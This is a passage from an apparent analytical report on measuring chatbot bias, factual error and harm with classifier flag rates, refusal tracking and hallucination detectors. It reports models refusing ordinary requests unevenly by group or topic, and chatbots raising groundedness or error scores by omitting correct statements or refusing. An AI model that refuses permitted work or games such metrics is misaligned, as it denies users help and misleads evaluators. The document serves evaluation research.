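where $\pi$ is the share of output that is harmful, $r$ is recall and $a$ is the false-alarm rate. Suppose a chatbot's output is harmful 1% of the time for both group A and group B, and recall is 80% for both. The false-alarm rate is 1% for A and 4% for B, perhaps because the classifier reacts to a dialect or to the name of an identity. The flag rates are then

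$$f_A = 0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.01 \approx 1.8\%,$$

$$f_B = 0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.04 \approx 4.8\%.$$

The chatbot appears to produce far more harmful output for B, although it treats the two groups identically. An analyst who assumed a 1% false-alarm rate for both groups would estimate that 4.8% of the output for B was harmful, nearly five times the true figure.

Unequal errors can also hide a real gap. If 3% of the output for B were harmful, but the classifier flagged only 27% of the harmful output and 1% of the rest, the overall flag rate for B would be 1.8%, the same as for A. This could happen if people insult B mostly in coded terms that were rare in the training data.

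Making the chatbot safer doesn't remove the false gap. If harmful output falls to 0.1% for both groups in the original example, the flag rates fall to about 1.1% for A and 4.1% for B. The ratio of B's rate to A's rises from 2.7 to 3.8, because a larger share of the remaining flags are false alarms.

An analyst who knows each group's error rates can correct for them:

$$\pi = \frac{f-a}{r-a}.$$

For B, this gives the correct rate, $(0.0476 - 0.04)/(0.80 - 0.04) = 0.01$. But the correction is very sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If the analyst put B's false-alarm rate at 3.5% instead of 4%, the estimate of harmful output would rise from 1% to about 1.6%. Measuring a 4% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes around 5,900 harmless texts from that group alone.

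Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, observed an apparent gap between dialects in a much older DeepMind model. They had the model continue tweets written in African American English and in English more typical of white Americans. After they removed toxic text from its training data, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective API was 22% for African American English tweets and 14% for the others. Human raters found no sign of this gap. They gave the continuations average toxicity scores of 0.02 and 0.04 respectively, a difference well within the margin of error, although they read only 100 texts for each dialect and could have missed a small gap. Many of the model's remaining high scores also seemed to be reactions to an identity word, since 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained "gay".

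Toxicity scores can be inaccurate on average and still usable for comparing groups. According to *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), Detoxify rated sentences 1.03 points less toxic than people did, and Perspective 0.82 points less. If a tool under-rates every group's texts by the same amount, subtracting one group's average from another's cancels the error. An average over all texts can't show whether the error is the same for every group.

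### When requests differ between groups

Even if both premises held, a difference in flag rates between groups wouldn't show bias in ordinary traffic, because different groups ask for different things. Suppose 10% of group A's requests and 30% of group B's are for violent fiction. The classifier flags 5% of replies to those requests and 1% of all other replies, whoever is asking. The flag rate is then 1.4% for A and 2.2% for B, although the chatbot gives both groups the same answers to the same questions. Comparing the groups within each topic would remove this gap if the topic labels are accurate and requests within a topic are alike.

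### Two polite letters

Two hypothetical tenants, Greg and Jamal, send a model the same message, with only the name changed: "My landlord won't return my deposit. Please write him a letter." Greg's letter cites the law, sets a 14-day deadline and mentions the small claims court. Jamal's letter thanks the landlord for his time and asks whether he might consider returning some of the money. Both letters are courteous, and a topic classifier labels both as housing while a harm classifier passes both. Either letter could be appropriate, since some tenants would rather avoid a conflict. The difference in treatment is visible only when the two letters are compared.

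Even then, one pair proves very little, because a chatbot's answers vary at random. If this one writes a firm letter half the time for everyone, only Greg will get a firm letter in a quarter of pairs, and only Jamal will in another quarter. If it writes firm letters for Greg 60% of the time and for Jamal 40% of the time, only Greg will get one in $0.6 \times 0.6 = 36\%$ of pairs, and only Jamal will in $0.4 \times 0.4 = 16\%$. The difference between these shares is 20 percentage points, the same as the difference between the two rates. Detecting this bias therefore requires many pairs and a label for how firm a letter is, which standard harm policies lack.

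### Refusals and the groups they fall on

A polite refusal is a more drastic form of unequal treatment, and many bias tests don't score it. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about American and North Korean people with current or past mental illness. Some questions were about feelings, such as how the model would feel about renting one of them a room, and others were about what to do in a matter such as housing assistance. On the questions about feelings, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On the questions about what to do, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. The other two models never refused.

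Bias audits often discard refusals before scoring because they contain hardly any text to judge. Kashif and colleagues included them and scored every response with two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. On the questions about feelings, one word list scored responses about North Koreans as 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans without refusals, and 1.95 times with them. For the two judges that didn't flag nearly everything, the ratio fell from 2.38 to 2.03 and from 4.96 to 3.78. The instruments scored most refusals as unbiased, so including them made the group that Llama refused more often look less badly treated.

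The other word list, HurtLex, did show a wider gap, but only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" was on the list of hurtful words. The effect disappeared once the team deleted that entry.

Kashif and colleagues are only partly right when they attribute the failure to instruments that score one response at a time and argue that a better judge would not be expected to fix it. Their own search for phrases such as "I can't" also checks one response at a time, yet these refusal labels were enough to reveal the gap once they were counted by nationality. The search has to be accurate, though. Twenty of Llama's refusals used a curly apostrophe, and a search for only the straight one would have missed them, reducing the measured ratio on the second kind of question from 1.76 to 1.15.

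Whether a higher refusal rate protects or harms a group depends on what users asked for, since refusing to write an insult protects its target but refusing to help with a job application harms the applicant. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found the highest refusal rates for prompts about Jews and Muslims and the lowest for prompts about Taoists. In Wyer and colleagues' study, GPT-5 without a system prompt refused 11.5% of the openings about women and 0.6% of those about men, mostly on the grounds that the answer could be harmful. Since the openings included "Why are women so", many of these refusals may have prevented demeaning text about women.

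The harm is clearer when the bias is against users. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models short biographies of simulated users who asked about political topics. Llama 3.1 refused 25% of requests when the biography described a mixed-race user and 43% when it described an Indigenous one. A count of toxic replies would not reveal this difference.

### Bias scores and hiring decisions

A bias score is most useful if it predicts how the model's use will affect people. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared short artificial tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, descriptions of typical users, and English exercises. Among seven models, the least biased model on the artificial tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than expected by chance.

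Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024), in *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, had ten language models score job applicants' résumés and students' essays, then simulated decisions that gave a limited number of places to the highest-scoring candidates. The gap between two groups' average scores had a correlation with the gap in their selection rates of only 0.13 for résumés, but 0.89 for essays.

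An average can mislead because only the top scores win. Suppose there is one place in each of three rounds. Greg scores 0.90 every time, while Jamal scores 0.89, 0.89 and 0.92. Both average 0.90, but Greg wins two places and Jamal one. Cyberey and colleagues recommend a measure that counts wins instead. They compare every candidate from one group with every candidate from the other and compute

$$RB = f - u,$$

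where $f$ is the share of pairs in which the first group's candidate scores higher, and $u$ is the share in which the second group's does. In the example, this is $6/9 - 3/9 = 1/3$. For résumés, its correlation with the selection gap was 0.86.

The hiring was simulated, and the scores were the models' ratings of applicants, not toxicity scores. The average score gap still failed for résumés, even though it was based on the same numbers that decided who got the job. A toxicity score is further removed from the decision, since a model can rank a candidate last without writing anything toxic.

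### OpenAI's paired names

Researchers have long studied discrimination by changing only a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent fictitious applications to employers, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to ChatGPT, which can remember a user's name and had access to it in about 15% of chats at the time.

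The OpenAI team took the first messages of real conversations and generated new replies as if the user had a different name. GPT-4o then compared two replies at a time. It had to decide whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom. One message asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Teaching projects for a woman and engineering projects for a man would count as a stereotype, and the opposite assignment as a reverse stereotype. The final measure is

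$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype}),$$

which removes differences due to chance, just as the subtraction did for the tenants' letters.

The instructions to GPT-4o didn't identify which group had received each reply. An earlier version did, and GPT-4o labeled nearly any difference harmful, often even after the team swapped the groups.

Over random English prompts, the net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model tested. In a sample of 20,000 chats, that means stereotyped pairs outnumber reversed ones by fewer than 20. The rate was much higher for some tasks and exceeded 2% when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote stories. The team found no significant differences in the quality of replies by gender or race. On the tasks they examined, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common in models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning.

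These rates depend on GPT-4o's judgement, which the team checked against a balanced group of human raters. The correlation was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for comparisons of Asian-sounding and white-sounding names, 0.67 for Black-sounding names and only 0.34 for Hispanic-sounding names, so the gender results are much more trustworthy than the Hispanic ones. The rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from a user's written profile.

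The method sends every message under both names, so differences in what groups ask don't affect the comparison. But because the wording stays the same, it can't detect bias against the way a group writes. It also covers only the first reply, so it would miss differences that build up over a conversation.

To find differences nobody had thought to look for, the team had GPT-4o read seven pairs of replies at a time and suggest features that differed between them, such as simpler language. GPT-4o then labelled thousands of pairs for each feature, and the team kept only the features with statistically significant differences. This method could in principle detect the difference between a firm letter and a timid one. But GPT-4o's labels for simpler language had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's labels, so some of the differences it finds may be too slight for people to notice.

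### Political slant

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. On border policy, for example, one version complains of "racist border militarization" and another says that the country is "being invaded". GPT-5 grades each reply from 0 to 1 for five faults:

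- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering only one side
- refusing to engage without a good reason

A toxicity classifier would miss most of these, because a calm, well-written reply can have any of them. GPT-5 can detect them in a single reply only because it also has the question and detailed instructions on what a fair answer looks like.

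The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones. The reference answers OpenAI wrote don't score zero either, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring bias in absolute terms. OpenAI also wrote the definition of fairness and the grading instructions, and supplied both the grader and the models it graded. It published no figure for how often people agree with the grader.

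OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. Most replies have nothing to do with politics, so this is a poor measure of how often political replies are biased. If one reply in 100 were political, almost 1% of political replies could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic tests for double standards more directly, by grading replies to paired prompts together. In an appendix to *Measuring political bias in Claude*, it regraded a sample of 250 prompts with GPT-5 instead of its usual grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Kashif and colleagues found the same weakness in their judges.

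Another approach is to ask the public to rate models' answers. When Andrew Hall of the Stanford Graduate School of Business and two co-authors did this, users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as leaning left. A small change to the prompt led many models to give more neutral answers, which more users trusted. Perceived slant measures trust well but fairness less reliably, because an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who believes something false.

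### Tracking refusals by topic

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) measured which subjects models avoid. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics, mostly from the Pew Research Center's list of research subjects, plus 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. Every two weeks their system, AI Watchman, asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat each page. It also ran the pages through OpenAI's moderation endpoint. Encyclopaedia articles rarely contain abuse, so most refusals would be unnecessary, and a cluster of them on one topic suggests that the topic itself triggers them.

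Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, and DeepSeek often refused topics that are sensitive in China. Repeating the test also revealed changes that no company had announced. GPT-4.1 began refusing many more pages about Israel in August 2025. GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion drugs, though the timing doesn't show that the two were related.

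Some refusals may have little to do with the page's subject. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the page's length, so a topic with long articles could look more censored than one with short articles. Dai and colleagues later retried such pages with shortened text. They question whether length was the real reason, because the models repeated other pages that were longer. The published rates also leave out replies that neither repeated the page nor openly refused.

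Topic labels are useful here because they sort the refusals used as evidence of bias. But the method tests only whether a model will repeat a text. A model that repeats every article on abortion could still argue for one side whenever a user asks its opinion.

### Where flag rates are useful

Flag counts work much better for openly hostile language. In Wyer and colleagues' audit, people found harm in 95% of the texts that both the sexism classifier and Detoxify had flagged, and in only 7% of those that both had passed. Average Perspective scores and average human ratings also fell together as Welbl and colleagues applied stronger filters to their model. If a new version of a chatbot suddenly starts using slurs about one group, a rise in flags is a quick warning that takes little effort to get, and someone can confirm it by reading a few dozen of the flagged texts.

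Flag rates are also more informative with matched prompts, which remove differences in what people ask. Suppose a tester sends 10,000 requests twice, once from Greg and once from Jamal. The classifier flags only Jamal's reply in 60 pairs and only Greg's in 20. The net gap is

$$\frac{60-20}{10{,}000} = 0.4\%.$$

If the name made no difference, each of these 80 one-sided flags would be equally likely to fall on either person, and a split as uneven as 60 to 20 would be extremely unlikely.

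The gap could still come from the classifier if it reacts to the name "Jamal". Replacing both names with the same placeholder before scoring removes that possibility. The tester can also score a single reply twice, changing only the name, so that any difference in score is the classifier's error. Wyer and colleagues scored each text together with its opening, which contained the word "women" or "men", so some of the gaps they measured may reflect the classifiers' reactions to those words.

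Checking the result with a second classifier helps only to a limited extent. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) scored replies to gender-swapped prompts with two sentiment tools, and the results had a correlation of 0.785 across 22 models. This makes it less likely that the ranking depends on one tool's quirks, but the tools could share a bias. Both also measure only sentiment, and a firm letter written for Greg might well score as less positive than a timid one written for Jamal.

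## Whether content labels can measure factual error

Suppose a chatbot gives one of these two answers to the parent who asks about paracetamol:

- "A healthy adult should take no more than eight 500 mg tablets in 24 hours."
- "A healthy adult should take no more than eighteen 500 mg tablets in 24 hours."

Suppose one answer gives the standard advice on a drug's maximum dose, and another allows more than twice the usual limit, enough to damage the liver. A content classifier gives both answers the same topic label and the same harm label.

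A classifier can learn that phrases like "what doctors won't tell you" often come with false claims, but a chatbot writes its mistakes in the same style as its correct answers. To tell them apart, the classifier must either have learned the relevant fact in training or have a source to check the answer against. *Mycelium* (2026), a study of methods for detecting hallucinations (a language model's false or unsupported statements), distinguishes three kinds of evidence: a supplied source, material from a search, and knowledge of the world at a particular date. The date matters because a correct answer can become wrong when a health authority changes its advice.

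### Errors in unflagged conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, counted errors in conversations that had no harm flags. They started with a million real chatbot conversations recorded in 2023 and removed every conversation that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged, as well as creative writing and code, which are hard to judge objectively. Annotators read 400 of the remaining conversations, each with two questions and two replies, and found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 replies, or 31.4%.

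That figure overstates factual error, because only 157 replies (about 20%) contradicted known facts. Most of the others didn't fit the user's request. In one, a user asked how to make amphetamines and the chatbot described the drug's effects instead, which many people would call a sensible way to avoid the question. The chatbots are also long out of date. But the flag count for this sample was zero by construction, so it would have been zero however many mistakes the chatbots made.

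### Whether a large model already knows the answer

A company could use a large language model to judge each reply. The model's training data almost certainly covers enough medicine for it to give the correct limit for paracetamol. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested models' factual recall more broadly, with 6,000 short questions on 42 professional topics that they had to answer without searching. The best models got 39% right in November 2025. By September 2026 the best score was 67%, by Claude Fable 5.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results page.

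The questions are deliberately difficult, so a judge model would know a much larger share of the facts that come up in ordinary conversations. Recognising a false statement may also be easier than recalling the right answer. The bigger concern is what the model does when it doesn't know. The benchmark's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and Fable 5.1 scored 43. It therefore answered about 67 − 43 = 24% of the questions wrongly. On the 33% that it didn't get right, it gave a wrong answer about

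$$\frac{24}{33} \approx 73\%$$

of the time, although the test's instructions tell models to answer only if they are confident. A judge with the same habit would sometimes flag a true statement because it contradicted a false belief.

Ren and colleagues tested the approach by asking six open models to judge the 800 replies without any source. Qwen-3-32B did best overall, catching 65% of the hallucinations. Its precision of 63% implies that it also flagged about 17% of the good replies. Gemma-3-27B caught 72% but flagged about 28% of the good replies. Letting several models vote didn't beat the best single model, because the models tended to make the same mistakes.

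These judges were much weaker than the best models of 2026, and the task is hard for people too. Ren and colleagues scored pairs of annotators against each other, treating one annotator's labels as correct, and found an average F1 of only 74%, compared with 64% for Qwen-3-32B. A stronger judge would probably catch more errors, but the result does not support trusting a judge model's verdicts without checking them against sources.

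### What misinformation categories catch

Misinformation made up more than a third of the chatbot failures in RealHarm. Some guard models have a category for misinformation, but these categories mostly cover people who want to spread false stories. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) measured how well guard models catch such requests. Khan, Dogan and colleagues collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found to be false and turned them into 440 requests for articles. They then substituted names from other countries and translated everything into eight languages.

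| Language | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

The table shows the share of requests that each version flagged. Khan and colleagues credit most of the improvement in Llama Guard 3 to a new label for defamation. That label covers false accusations against people, so it doesn't apply to a request for an article about how full-time jobs fell throughout the Biden administration. Khan and colleagues found that this request fits none of the model's categories.

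It isn't clear that Llama Guard 3 responds to falsehood even when it flags a request. All the requests in the test were based on false claims, so the test can't show whether the model would also flag a request for an article about a real scandal, which names a person and makes an accusation. One template asks for an article about two cases of Marburg virus in a given country. The story would be false in most countries but could be true during an outbreak, and a classifier without access to the news can't determine whether it is true.

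Results for health misinformation also lack a comparison with true statements. In the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, guard models caught between 6% (MetaHateBERT, built to detect hate speech) and 86% (MD-Judge) of 591 harmful health prompts. Llama Guard 4 caught 57% and gpt-oss-safeguard 22%. The benchmark's harmless texts were general web passages, so even the 86% doesn't show that MD-Judge can tell true medical advice from false. The team had also removed 115 misinformation and disinformation prompts from two of its source datasets because they fall under accountability, not safety, in its framework.

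All these tests use prompts, whereas a chatbot's ordinary mistakes are in its replies. A wrong date or an invented citation is usually new, so it can't be on a list of known false stories. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), between 3.6% and 5.0% of the software packages that five models mentioned didn't exist. An invented package name looks like a real one, so checking it means looking it up. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that hallucinations were still appearing in court filings by prominent law firms in April 2026. An invented precedent in a contract dispute would contain little for a guard model to flag.

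### Topic as a warning sign

A topic label can't show that a reply is wrong, but it might show where errors are more common. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are about health, and 8% of those contain an error, compared with 3% of all other replies. In 10,000 replies there are 80 errors about health and 270 about other things. A company that treats every health reply as suspect catches

$$\frac{80}{80+270} \approx 23\%$$

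of the errors, and only 8% of the replies it flags are wrong. As an error detector this is very poor, since it misses 270 errors and flags 920 correct replies.

Health labels are more useful for choosing which replies to review than for measuring error. Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies are about health, and 8% of those contain errors, compared with 3% of replies on other topics. A reviewer who checks 1,000 health replies will find about 80 errors, compared with 35 in 1,000 replies chosen at random. This helps if the company wants examples of mistakes to fix, or if errors about health do the most damage. To estimate the overall error rate, the reviewer also has to sample the other topics and weight the results by their share of traffic: 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 3% = 3.5%. Counting health labels can't replace this review, because the count would stay the same even if the error rate on health doubled.

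The method also requires knowing which topics are risky, which depends on the model and its tools. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models difficult questions in four fields, with two follow-up questions in each conversation, and told them to cite sources. The table shows some of the error rates.

| Model | Law | Research papers | Medical guidelines | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
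| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| The same with web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| The same with web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

A statement counted as an error if the cited source didn't exist or didn't support it, so a true statement with a bad citation counted too. These rates therefore don't mean that three-quarters of GPT-5.2's medical statements were false. The code column shows the share of whole replies that used a nonexistent package or function, or invented an option for a real one, so it isn't directly comparable with the other columns.

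Without web search, Opus 4.5's error rate on medical guidelines was nearly twice its rate on law. A company that chose to audit medical replies for this reason and then turned on web search would have been auditing the subject with the slightly lower error rate. Language models had a very bad reputation on law after a 2024 study, cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, found hallucination rates of 58% to 88% on questions about American court cases. Yet in Fan and colleagues' test, the models without search did much better on law than on medicine.

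Differences between models can be just as large. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026) measured errors when small models called outside tools. Llama 3.1 8B made errors in 61% of finance tasks and 22% of general ones, but for the even smaller Qwen 2.5 0.5B the rates were 17% and 20%. Knowing that a task was about finance would therefore have helped predict errors by Llama but not by Qwen. Ren and colleagues found the highest rates in their old conversations, 60% each, for mathematics and for dates and calendars. Those figures are rough because they had an average of only about 17 conversations per topic.

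Fan and colleagues also ran a controlled test with short questions in five fields, including history, geography and art. The field made no clear difference, but the obscurity of the subject did. Models often gave wrong answers about real but little-known artworks and research papers, and were more likely to decline to answer about fictitious ones. The researchers suggest that a model has seen just enough about an obscure subject to make a guess. A topic label doesn't record obscurity, so a question about a famous drug and one about a rare disease both count as medicine.

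Topic labels don't help to find errors in a specialised chatbot's answers. *K-FinHallu* (2026) describes a field test of a finance chatbot in which human assessors marked 960 of 2,265 answers as faulty. Experts examined 434 of these and confirmed 224 as hallucinations, which suggests a rate of about 22% for all answers if the 434 were typical. Nearly all of the chatbot's answers, right or wrong, would presumably get the label "finance".

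### Checking an answer against a source

Many company chatbots search a set of documents before answering, so software can compare the answer with the passages the chatbot was given. This is called a groundedness check. For the paracetamol question, the passage might come from a patient leaflet that gives the limit as eight tablets, and the check would have to detect that an answer of "eighteen" contradicts it.

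The method that needs the least computation counts how many short word sequences in the answer also occur in the source. *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) tested this on answers to financial questions. Most faithful answers had more overlap than the hallucinated ones, but a quarter of the faithful answers had an overlap of 15% or less because they paraphrased the source. Three-quarters of the hallucinated answers had an overlap of at least 24%. A company that flagged everything below 24% would catch only a quarter of the hallucinations and flag at least a quarter of the faithful answers. The method is especially weak for errors like "eighteen", where a single wrong word leaves the rest of the overlap intact.

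Better methods compare meaning. *GSAR* (2026) describes several of them. HHEM, from the company Vectara, is a small classifier that reads the source and the answer and returns a verdict of hallucinated or not. RAGAS has a language model split the answer into single statements, decide whether the source supports each one, and compute

$$\text{groundedness} = \frac{\text{statements the source supports}}{\text{all statements in the answer}}.$$

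TruLens uses a language model to score separately whether the retrieved passages are relevant to the question, whether they support the answer, and whether the answer addresses the question. Scoring the passages' relevance separately is useful because an answer can accurately reflect a retrieved leaflet that is about the wrong drug.

Researchers have also tried to avoid running a second model by using the chatbot's attention, which indicates how strongly each word it writes draws on each part of the source. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026) tested this on clinical summaries, using labels from Claude Opus 4.6 as the ground truth. On summaries by Qwen3-8B, the method had an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple comparison of sentence embeddings reached 0.70.

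Short answers make groundedness scores unstable. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (2026) reports scores between 79% and 86% on four benchmarks, but 67% on a set of numerical facts. The paper attributes the lower score to small differences in units or in the date of the data, which reduce the score sharply when an answer contains only two or three statements. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the developers of the tested system, and an outdated figure can be a real error.

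A chatbot can also raise its score by saying less. An answer with ten statements, eight of them supported by the source, scores 80%. If the chatbot drops the two unsupported statements and the four most difficult supported ones, the score rises to 100%, but the user gets half as much correct information. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) warns about this effect and recommends also checking which correct statements have disappeared. Refusals can similarly lower error rates. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, 5.0% of the packages GPT-5.4-mini mentioned were invented, the highest share among the models tested. Yet only 2.2% of its replies contained an invented package, the lowest share, mainly because it refused nearly a third of the requests.

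The check's most serious weakness is that it cannot detect an error in its source. If the leaflet has a misprint and gives the limit as eighteen tablets, the check approves the dangerous answer and flags the correct one. A more accurate checker would make this worse because it would enforce the misprint more reliably. Assessors in the *K-FinHallu* field test recorded outdated reference documents as one of the faults. An answer that repeats last year's interest rate passes a groundedness check against last year's document. Preventing this requires keeping the documents correct and up to date, or adding a second check against an independent source.

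### Verifying claims one at a time

When there is no trusted document, software can search for evidence. Older systems such as FActScore and SAFE split a long answer into single claims and check each one. Fan and colleagues built a more thorough version for *HalluHard*:

1. A language model extracts claims from the reply, along with the source that the chatbot cited for each.
2. A second step writes search queries and retrieves five results at a time. It stops when it has enough evidence, or after five rounds.
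3. The software downloads the most promising web pages and PDFs in full and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. A language model gives two verdicts, on whether the cited source exists and on whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can search the web itself takes over.

The second verdict, whether the source supports the claim, matters most once chatbots can search. With web search, Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for only 7% of its claims about research papers, but in 30% of cases the source didn't support the claim. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning, the figures were 6% and 52%. In one example from the paper, a model cited SimpleQA, a real test, and said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, though the cited paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. Software that only checked whether each citation existed would have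 missed most of these errors.

To test the system, two postgraduates manually checked more than 120 claims from ten replies, which took about ten hours. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the verdicts about content. The system agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time, and SAFE agreed with it 81.8% of the time. SAFE reads only the snippets on a search results page, so it can reject a true claim when the evidence is in a table or footnote. The gap between the two systems is uncertain because the test used so few claims, all from one field.

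An agreement of 88% is less comfortable for whole replies than for single claims. Suppose that a checker wrongly rejects 12% of true claims, independently of one another. A reply with 12 claims, all true, then has a

$$1 - 0.88^{12} \approx 78\%$$

chance of at least one false alarm. A company would do better to report the share of claims that fail, and to correct it for the checker's known errors, than to block every reply with a failed claim.

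The searches for ten replies cost about 11 cents, plus the language model's fees. That is affordable for an audit of a few thousand replies, but checking every message would be expensive and would make users wait for the searches to finish. Khan and colleagues found that checking facts by search reduced the false articles that models wrote by up to 53%, but by much less in some languages and regions, where reliable information is harder to find. A search can also return a page that repeats the false claim, though the checker may notice a conflict if it finds several independent pages.

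### Probes for invented names

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) looked for errors while the model was still generating text. They used probes, which read the model's internal activations and add almost no computation. They targeted names, dates, citations and similar details because software can mark exactly where each one starts and ends.

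Several open models wrote long answers full of specific facts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then marked each name or date as supported or not, and the probe learned to predict these labels. In use, the probe gives every token a score between 0 and 1. The highest score within a name or date becomes the score for the whole name or date, because the error may be in only part of it, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

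On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87. A more elaborate version, which also makes small trainable changes to the model's own layers, reached 0.90. Such changes can affect what the model writes, so training included a penalty that keeps its output close to the original. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several answers to the same question differ, reached only 0.71. It also takes far more compute because the model has to generate all of those answers. The probes did equally well on medical questions that were not in their training data.

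The better probe caught 72% of the invented names and dates at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the real ones. A correct answer with 30 names and dates would therefore get about three false alarms. Some of these apparent false alarms may be labelling errors. When the team planted errors in Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of them and wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged details as errors.

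The probe needs no source because it relies on traces of what the chatbot has learned, but this also limits what it can find. It isn't designed to detect a false connection between real things, such as "Alexander Fleming discovered paracetamol". It is also unlikely to react to a falsehood that the model learned as fact, for example from an outdated medical guideline that thousands of websites had copied.

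Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping the chatbot when the probe's score crossed a threshold and replacing its answer with a statement that it didn't know. On a set of short factual questions, the remaining answers were more reliable, but reducing errors by a worthwhile amount also removed about half of the correct answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for commercial use.

Counting flags over many replies requires less accuracy than blocking individual replies. If 5% of the names and dates in a chatbot's answers are invented, a probe with these error rates flags 0.05 × 0.72 + 0.95 × 0.10 ≈ 13% of them. If the invented share doubles to 10%, the probe flags about 16%. The count greatly overstates the number of errors, but unlike a count of health labels, it rises when the chatbot invents more. A company would still have to check by hand that the probe's error rates hadn't changed,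 particularly after replacing the model it reads.

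## Whether flag rates can measure harmful output

Harm labels are at least about harm, so counting them looks like a more natural way to measure harmful output than to measure bias or factual error. But a company that says harmful content fell by half could be counting any of four things:

- **Harmful requests:** users ask for something the policy forbids.
- **Harmful responses:** the chatbot's replies break the policy.
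- **Real help with harm:** the replies make harm easier to do than it would have been without the chatbot.
- **Harm done:** somebody gets hurt.

If a user asks a chatbot how to poison his brother's dinner, the request is harmful even if the chatbot refuses. A response that encourages him but gives him nothing he can use is harmful, though it doesn't count as real help. Harm can also occur when the counts of harmful requests, harmful responses and real help are all zero, as when a parent asks an innocent question about a dose and follows the chatbot's wrong answer.

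The counts can move in different directions. Suppose a video about tricking a chatbot doubles the number of harmful requests in April, just after the company has trained its model to refuse more of them. The new model also knows more, so a larger share of its harmful responses are useful to the people who asked. These figures are invented:

| | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
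| Refusals of those requests | 800 | 1,900 |
| Harmful responses | 200 | 100 |
| Responses that give real help | 20 | 30 |

Ignoring false alarms, a prompt classifier with 80% recall flags 800 requests in March and 1,600 in April. A response classifier with the same recall flags 160 replies in March and 80 in April. The chatbot could therefore look twice as dangerous or twice as safe, depending on which count is used. In fact, it gave real help more often, which neither count shows.

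Recording refusals separately, as in the self-assessment that Zhang and colleagues describe, removes some of this confusion, because Anthropic can then count the harmful requests that Claude didn't refuse. Some of those requests may still not have produced harmful responses, since a chatbot can answer the safe part of a request and leave out the rest, as Mishra and colleagues found in their audit. To recognise real help, a reviewer must know the subject and be able to judge what the user could have found elsewhere. Any resulting harm appears in the logs only if the user comes back and mentions it.

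### From a flag rate to a share of harmful replies

Even a count of harmful responses needs correcting for the classifier's mistakes. The formula that corrects a group's flag rate applies here too, with $q$ for the share of replies that the classifier flags, FPR for its false-alarm rate and $\pi$ for the share that are harmful:

$$\pi = \frac{q - \text{FPR}}{\text{recall} - \text{FPR}}.$$

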